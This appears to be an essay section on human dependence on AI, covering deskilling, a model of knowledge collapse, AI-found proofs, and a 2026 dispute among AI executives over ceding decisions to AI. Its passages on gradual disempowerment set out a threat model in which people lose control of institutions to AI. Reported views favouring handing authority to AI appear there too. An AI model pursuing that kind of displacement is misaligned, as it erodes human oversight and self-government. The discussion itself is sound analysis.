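In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns against optimising for immediate approval. It also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because that would replace the person's judgement with its own. If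 a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but the decision remains hers.

That is a sensible balance, but it limits how much protection users will get. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a student who insists on the answer can presumably still get it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

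Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The document defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and distinguishes it from pleasing them.

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has published test scenarios to measure how closely they follow it. These tests examine only the models' replies, so researchers would have to test the users themselves to find out whether the replies strengthen anyone's abilities.

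OpenAI also gives a reason not to expect capability alone to solve the problem. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. A more capable model may be better at working out whether a student wants to learn or just wants to go to bed, but that doesn't determine how much of tonight's sleep is worth giving up for next month's exam.

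### Writing, calculators and obsolete skills

This restraint is unnecessary if the lost skill is no longer worth having. On this view, a skill is a means to a result. Someone who gets the result just as reliably from a tool loses nothing important when the skill fades, and gains the time she would have spent practising.

The history of writing gives this argument some support. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of writing. The king fears that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories, and will seem wise without knowing much. He was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But writing preserves far more than anyone could remember, and hardly anyone would give it up to regain the memory people once had.

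The calculator is a better test because researchers have measured its effects. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Ellington found that pupils' skills improved when they could use calculators in tests as well as in lessons. When they couldn't use them in tests, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm.

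The feared loss mostly did not happen, but this supports the obsolete-skill argument less than it seems to. Schools kept teaching arithmetic, so the studies don't show what happens when people lose the skill and rely on the machine. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply, while a chatbot can read the question and solve the whole problem. A chatbot can also answer questions, which Socrates complained a text cannot do, and this makes it both a better teacher than a book and a more complete substitute for thinking.

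### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he, like her, knew the address even before he looked it up.

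Clark and Chalmers did not think every tool counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, can find things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though they were less sure this was necessary.

If they are right, the withdrawal test is misleading. Asking Otto to find the museum without his notebook would be like testing Inga after damaging part of her brain. A low score would show the effect of losing the notebook, not that Otto had been unable to find the museum before.

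A chatbot only partly meets these conditions. It is nearly always available, but a company can suddenly change its answers, and most of what it writes is new to the user. The condition of automatic trust is the most problematic, because trusting a source without checking is both how Otto uses his notebook and what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. People may do this even when the source is often wrong. A tool can therefore be part of someone's mind and still mislead them, as a false memory does.

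The extended-mind argument gets stronger as AI improves, because more reliable AI would better deserve the kind of trust Otto places in his notebook. But even if an ability belongs to Otto and his notebook together, he would lose it if he lost the notebook.

### When the tool fails or disappears

Whether the loss of a skill matters depends on how often the tool fails and how much harm each failure does. Suppose an office system is down for ten days a year, and staff who have kept in practice can do half the work by hand. The office loses five days' work a year. If a better system is down for only one day a year, but the staff can no longer do any of the work by hand, the office loses one day's work and is better off despite the lost skill.

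Greater reliability increases total harm only if the harm from each failure grows faster than failures become rarer. That is unlikely in an office but possible in a cockpit, where a crew that has forgotten how to navigate might turn a minor fault into a crash.

People who lose a skill can also have something else to fall back on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control of a lower-level task and still have control at a higher level. A driver with no sense of direction still controls where he goes if he carries a second navigation device or can ask for directions. To stay in control, he needs enough options to deal with whatever goes wrong.

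A company can withdraw an AI product even when it works perfectly, as when Chinese apps closed their custom characters to comply with a new rule. Technical progress does not reduce this risk, and people lose more when the product they depend on is better. Someone who uses AI to write code can switch to another supplier, but switching does not protect someone who is attached to a particular companion.

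### Judging the tool's work

People also need some skills to tell whether a tool has done its job. This reason for keeping a skill weakens as the tool makes fewer errors, because each check is less likely to find one, as in the example of the accountant's invoices. Most people already trust lifts they couldn't inspect themselves, because someone else inspects them.

Once an AI is clearly better than people at a task, human checking may add errors instead of removing them. Judging the work is still important, but people's own skill at the task no longer helps much. They would have to rely on results they can observe, such as whether a bridge stands up, or on a second AI that doesn't share the first one's faults.

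More reliable AI helps least when people have to decide what to ask for. In Sharma and colleagues' forest example, a chatbot could write the woman a flawless public comment that she would have disagreed with if she had thought about it. She needs to know what she values and recognise when a text doesn't express it. Many people find out what they value by writing the comment themselves. People need this skill even when the AI makes no errors, and better AI may make it more important by letting them act on half-formed wishes more easily.

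### Skills that people value for themselves

A skill can be worth keeping even when machines are better at it. Some sailors love steering by the stars, and people still study chess because they enjoy playing well, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. The case for keeping the ability to comfort a friend is stronger, because part of the comfort's value depends on who gives it.

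More reliable AI doesn't weaken this reason, but it removes the practical need that kept people practising. Cars had a similar effect on walking. People who once had to walk now have to decide to exercise, and many who would like to be fit never get round to it.

The argument applies only to some skills, though. Few people would feel their lives were poorer without long division, and those who love it can keep doing it. The argument also doesn't justify making people practise for their own good. It is most persuasive when applied to abilities nearly everyone wants, such as thinking a problem through or keeping a friendship going, and to children, who can't yet know what they will value.

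### Safeguards and their cost in time

Someone who wants to keep a skill can schedule regular practice without AI. *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice. If skill declines by the same percentage each month, and each half-day session fully restores it, it is easy to estimate how much time different schedules would take to maintain the skill.

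| Time between sessions | Gains in accuracy lost before the next session | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 2.4% |
| 3 months | 27% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 47% | 0.4% |

These figures are for people who otherwise never use the skill, and one session may not restore it. No trial has shown that such a schedule keeps people from losing skills when they use AI, and it is unclear from the Polish colonoscopy study whether regular days without AI would help.

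Another safeguard is to try a task before asking AI for help, as Shaw recommends. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and one minute with AI. Trying for three minutes first cuts the time saved from nine minutes to six. There is little direct evidence that this helps, since trying first made little difference in the trial with data science students.

There is more evidence on getting learners to use AI for help instead of answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool.

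| What the researchers changed | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Gave a structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Gave written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| Had the tutor withhold answers | +0.18 |
| Required students to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Gave written guidance, in a different experiment | No gain in exam scores |
| Had the tutor guide students step by step | No clear difference from ordinary ChatGPT |

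Four of the six raised scores. This is better evidence than the chat logs because these learners did not choose their group. The size of the benefit is hard to predict, since written guidance worked in one experiment but not in the other, where students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but their exam results did not improve.

Written guidance requires almost no time or money. Working through hints takes longer, though the extra time may be modest. In the Middlebury trial, students who had AI do the work spent about 15% less time on the task than those who used it to help them understand, but this difference could be due to chance.

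Outside a classroom, a student can avoid all these safeguards by opening a different chatbot. A tutor that withholds answers therefore works best when a teacher controls which tools are available, or when the student already wants to learn.

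## Shared knowledge and human influence in a society that depends on AI

A student who works through a tutor's hints does it for her own sake, but what she learns may also help others. If she becomes a programmer and tracks down an obscure fault, she can publish the solution. Suppose each of 100 programmers meets a different fault. Solving it by hand and writing it up takes an hour, and the write-up later saves each of the other 99 programmers two minutes on problems that AI can't solve. An AI fixes the fault in one minute but leaves no write-up. Each programmer saves 59 minutes by using the AI, so they all use it. But each then loses the 198 minutes that the others' write-ups would have saved her, and ends up 139 minutes worse off.

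Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Economists call the benefit of the write-up an externality because it goes to people other than the one who decides whether to produce it. Models that follow one learner's skill leave out losses to other people.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model around this externality. In each period, each person has to estimate something that is the same for everybody, such as how a disease works, and something specific to their own case, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth.

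The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If a person's precision is x, the chance that her estimate is right is

G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. More precision always helps, but each further unit helps less.

Let X be the precision of shared knowledge and Y the precision of what she knows about her own case. Some of Y comes from what she knows at the start (Y₀), some from her effort to learn (e), and some from the AI's advice, whose accuracy is A:

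Y = Y₀ + be + A

Her payoff is the value of being right minus the cost of effort:

payoff = (1 − c)G(X) + cG(X)G(Y) − e^α / α

The middle term multiplies the two kinds of knowledge, so knowing her own case is worthless without shared knowledge. A doctor who has recorded every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands. She chooses the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gained:

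cbG(X)g(Y) = e^(α−1)

Here g is the slope of G, and G flattens as Y rises. Better AI advice raises Y and so reduces her effort, while more shared knowledge increases her effort.

Her effort also adds a little to shared knowledge, but too little for her to notice any benefit. Added up over the n people who pool what they learn, these contributions determine what the next generation inherits:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + kne) + d

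The constant k is how much each unit of effort adds, and d is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

The table shows where this process settles for one invented set of numbers (Y₀ = b = c = k = 1, α = 2, n = 10, d = 0.25).

| Accuracy of AI advice (A) | Effort | Shared part right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 76% | 85% | 65% |
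| 2 | 0.034 | 69% | 92% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 45% | 99% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 20% | 99.9% | 20% |

People do best with moderately accurate advice. With very accurate advice, they know almost everything about their own cases but little about the wider world. Better advice still helps the person who receives it at the time, but it harms people who come later, because they inherit less shared knowledge.

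In this example, shared knowledge declines smoothly as the advice improves. It can collapse suddenly only if people's effort responds very strongly to the reward for it. If α is below 1.25, a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than 4%. A society can then be trapped, because less shared knowledge makes learning less rewarding, and less learning reduces shared knowledge further. Once the advice passes a certain accuracy, shared knowledge falls to zero no matter how much there was at first.

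Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how responsive effort is, but 4 would be high. At that level, a doctor would study about a third less if the reward for studying fell by 10%. They note that professional rules, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive. The smooth decline therefore seems to describe medicine better than the collapse does.

### Making advice less accurate on purpose

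Under the proposed policy, a regulator adds random errors to the AI's advice. If shared knowledge has run low, the regulator first blocks all personalised advice, so people have to learn for themselves again. Once knowledge recovers, it allows advice up to the accuracy that is best in the long run and permanently forbids anything more accurate.

This policy is optimal only by a standard that ignores the transition. Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by average welfare over an endless future, so losses during a ban of any finite length don't affect the comparison. But patients would go without good advice during the ban. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since people could use a foreign chatbot.

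The model also supports a much easier remedy, which is to pool what people learn more effectively. Better pooling, represented by a larger n, raises welfare whenever some shared knowledge survives. Paying programmers to publish their solutions would work similarly, without giving anyone worse advice.

### Would everyone stop contributing?

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period, so they all cut back on learning together, and nobody learns something now because it will be useful in ten years. Real societies have specialists who spend decades on one subject. The model also leaves out people who learn out of curiosity or for the respect of colleagues, which are the reasons many people write for Wikipedia.

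A few such people could make a large difference. In the example above, people without AI add about 1.7 units to shared knowledge each period. If enthusiasts kept adding 0.5 units however good the AI became, people with the most accurate advice would get both parts right 72% of the time instead of 20%. That is also better than the 61% they would manage with the enthusiasts but no AI.

But those enthusiasts start as beginners, and beginners who never acquire basic skills can't replace the specialists who retire.

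Some evidence suggests that people are contributing less to shared knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity fell by about 25% relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. The average quality of posts did not change, so the site was not just losing its worst questions. But the study measured posts, and programmers may have kept learning without posting, or needed fewer new posts because ChatGPT had already been trained on the old ones.

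### Theorems that nobody has read

The model's third assumption, that new shared knowledge comes only from people, is now false in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

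Acemoglu and colleagues foresaw this kind of exception. In an extension of their model, AI adds its own discoveries, so shared knowledge never falls to zero. More accurate advice still lowers it, but they hold AI's contribution fixed as the advice improves. In practice, AI's advice and its ability to make discoveries have improved together. If discovery improves fast enough, shared knowledge could grow even as people stop learning.

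People would not necessarily share in that knowledge. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to finish it. For many purposes this doesn't matter. A cryptographer can rely on a theorem without having read its proof, just as most people rely on vaccines without knowing any immunology.

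However, understanding also helps people see what to ask next and notice when a result does not apply to their own case. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to judge whether it is the statement they meant to prove. If AI does all of this too, its discoveries make up for people's lack of understanding in practice, but people become wholly dependent on it.

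So far, mathematicians have been catching up quickly. A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared five days after the first version, and the same reader could finish it in about five weeks. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a computer science result whose proof came from an Anthropic model. They simplified the proof and strengthened the result. These researchers acquired their exceptional training before AI could do such work.

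Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check the answers. No such check exists for much of what a community knows, such as which written procedures a hospital's nurses actually follow.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as warning that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. People who don't understand what their institutions are doing will find it hard to correct them.

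### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if they understood them perfectly. Their premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore press for better treatment by striking or taking their money elsewhere, as well as by voting.

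Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since a government that relies on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less. Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Existing institutions may therefore continue to protect people when the government needs them less, although Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to do nearly everything.

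The next premise is that AI removes this need. A company that keeps its staff while its competitors switch to cheaper AI may go out of business, so each company has a reason to switch even if its managers would prefer that none did. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Both cases are larger versions of the programmers' problem.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that formal powers will weaken along with the informal ones. People would still have votes and money, but companies could earn more by selling to other companies' AI systems than to people, and officials could rely on AI for information and enforcement. Losses in one area would spread to others, since whoever controls the economy can pay for political campaigns and for the films and news that shape what voters want. At some point, people would have too little influence to reverse the process.

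This could happen without any AI rebelling. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a similar possibility in which society comes to rely on systems it doesn't understand and can "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malice on anyone's part.

### Votes, shares and loyal AI

The premise about formal powers attracts the most criticism. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online discussion of the argument, asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the neglect. Both are good questions. People who own the companies that own the AI can grow richer as their labour loses its value.

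That protects people only in proportion to what they own, and many own almost nothing. They would depend on tax-funded benefits, and therefore on their votes. A vote is worth less to someone whose information comes from systems that serve somebody else, but it is still far from worthless. The critics are right that the argument lacks a convincing explanation for its last step, in which a majority that still has the vote fails to use it.

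Another objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI that shared their goals could give them more effective control over their circumstances. It also suggests that society could deal with problems as they appear, since they would develop slowly. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

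*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another discussion, includes a reply on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues arguing that loyal AI might not be enough. If every country in an arms race had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to stop, or they might compete to make irrevocable threats before their rivals could. The argument depends heavily on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter, which the reply acknowledges is uncertain.

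*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the further hopes that AI will remain a tool and that law will protect people. If AI remains a tool, everyone who doesn't control it still depends on the goodwill of those who do. The right to make contracts supports cooperation only while the stronger party gains more from continuing to trade than from breaking the agreement. Laws would protect people who had lost their leverage only if someone could still enforce them. Keeping control of chips and data centres is one way to retain some leverage.

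Predictions of this kind have also tended to be premature. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people who expected AI to displace humanity would have predicted far more unemployment by now, given what AI can do. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball also admitted he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete human ones. Low unemployment is good evidence that the second premise has not come true yet, but weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

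*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more basic challenge by questioning whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. If institutions already neglected people before AI, any test for gradual disempowerment would have to measure change from that level of neglect rather than from an ideal.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone else, more people will die if it isn't allowed to. They compare this to driving, which people would have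 good reason to give up if self-driving cars proved safer.

Mills linked this view to past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. *All Watched Over* (2026) objects that this makes AI like a parent deciding how to reward the children. But Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions, even where they decide worse than AI would.

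Other executives rejected the idea of a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball despises what he calls the silent consensus that people will lose their leading role. He says people accept this because they believe it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. One employee of a large AI company expressed that resignation in *Handing over humanity*, telling Teslo (2026) that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but he could see no other.

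Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination or legitimacy. He opposes letting AI govern but has a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He would also accept limits on how independently AI builds its successors.

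*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

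Both sides say they reject government by AI, and both sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. The important disagreement is over whether doing tasks can be kept separate from governing. Deciding one application for housing benefit is a task. If AI decides all of them, and also drafts the rules and summarises the complaints for ministers, it is doing much of the governing, although nobody voted to hand that over. Amodei's distinction doesn't protect against this unless somebody keeps track of how much AI does in total, and neither does "human control" if it means a minister who approves whatever the system recommends.

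### Work, retirement and being needed

People who kept all their political influence could still lose something if nobody needed them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by imagining that technology has solved every practical problem. In his "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with other activities. In "deep redundancy", those activities also lose their practical point. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill makes everyone fit, or to spend an afternoon choosing a present if an AI would choose a better one.

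Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive. People can adopt goals that require their own effort, as they do in games, where having a machine make the moves would defeat the point. Other people can also give someone a purpose. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take his place.

Nobody has lived in such a world, so the closest evidence comes from people who stop working today. Paul and Moser (2009) combined more than 300 studies of unemployment and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Studies that followed the same people over time suggest that unemployment is partly a cause of these problems, not just a result. But losing a job also means losing income, and often status.

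Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work from those of income in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received a paid job, some received the same amount of money without a job, and some received neither. The job improved well-being substantially more than the money alone, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

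By contrast, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021) found that retiring tended to increase Americans' sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked. The study compared people around the ages at which they could start drawing a state pension. In Germany, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, but nobody expected them to work any more.

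This suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. That part of the misery should disappear if nobody had to work. Retirement is still an imperfect guide to such a world, because retired people can look back on decades of being useful, and many have grandchildren to look after. A 20-year-old whom no employer had ever needed would have neither.

She could still be needed by her friends and family. Li suggested that students who texted a stranger became less lonely partly because they had someone to support, which the chatbot could not offer them. If AI took over only paid work, people would keep this source of purpose and might have more time for it. But if an AI companion comforted her friends so well that they stopped calling her, she would lose some of that purpose.
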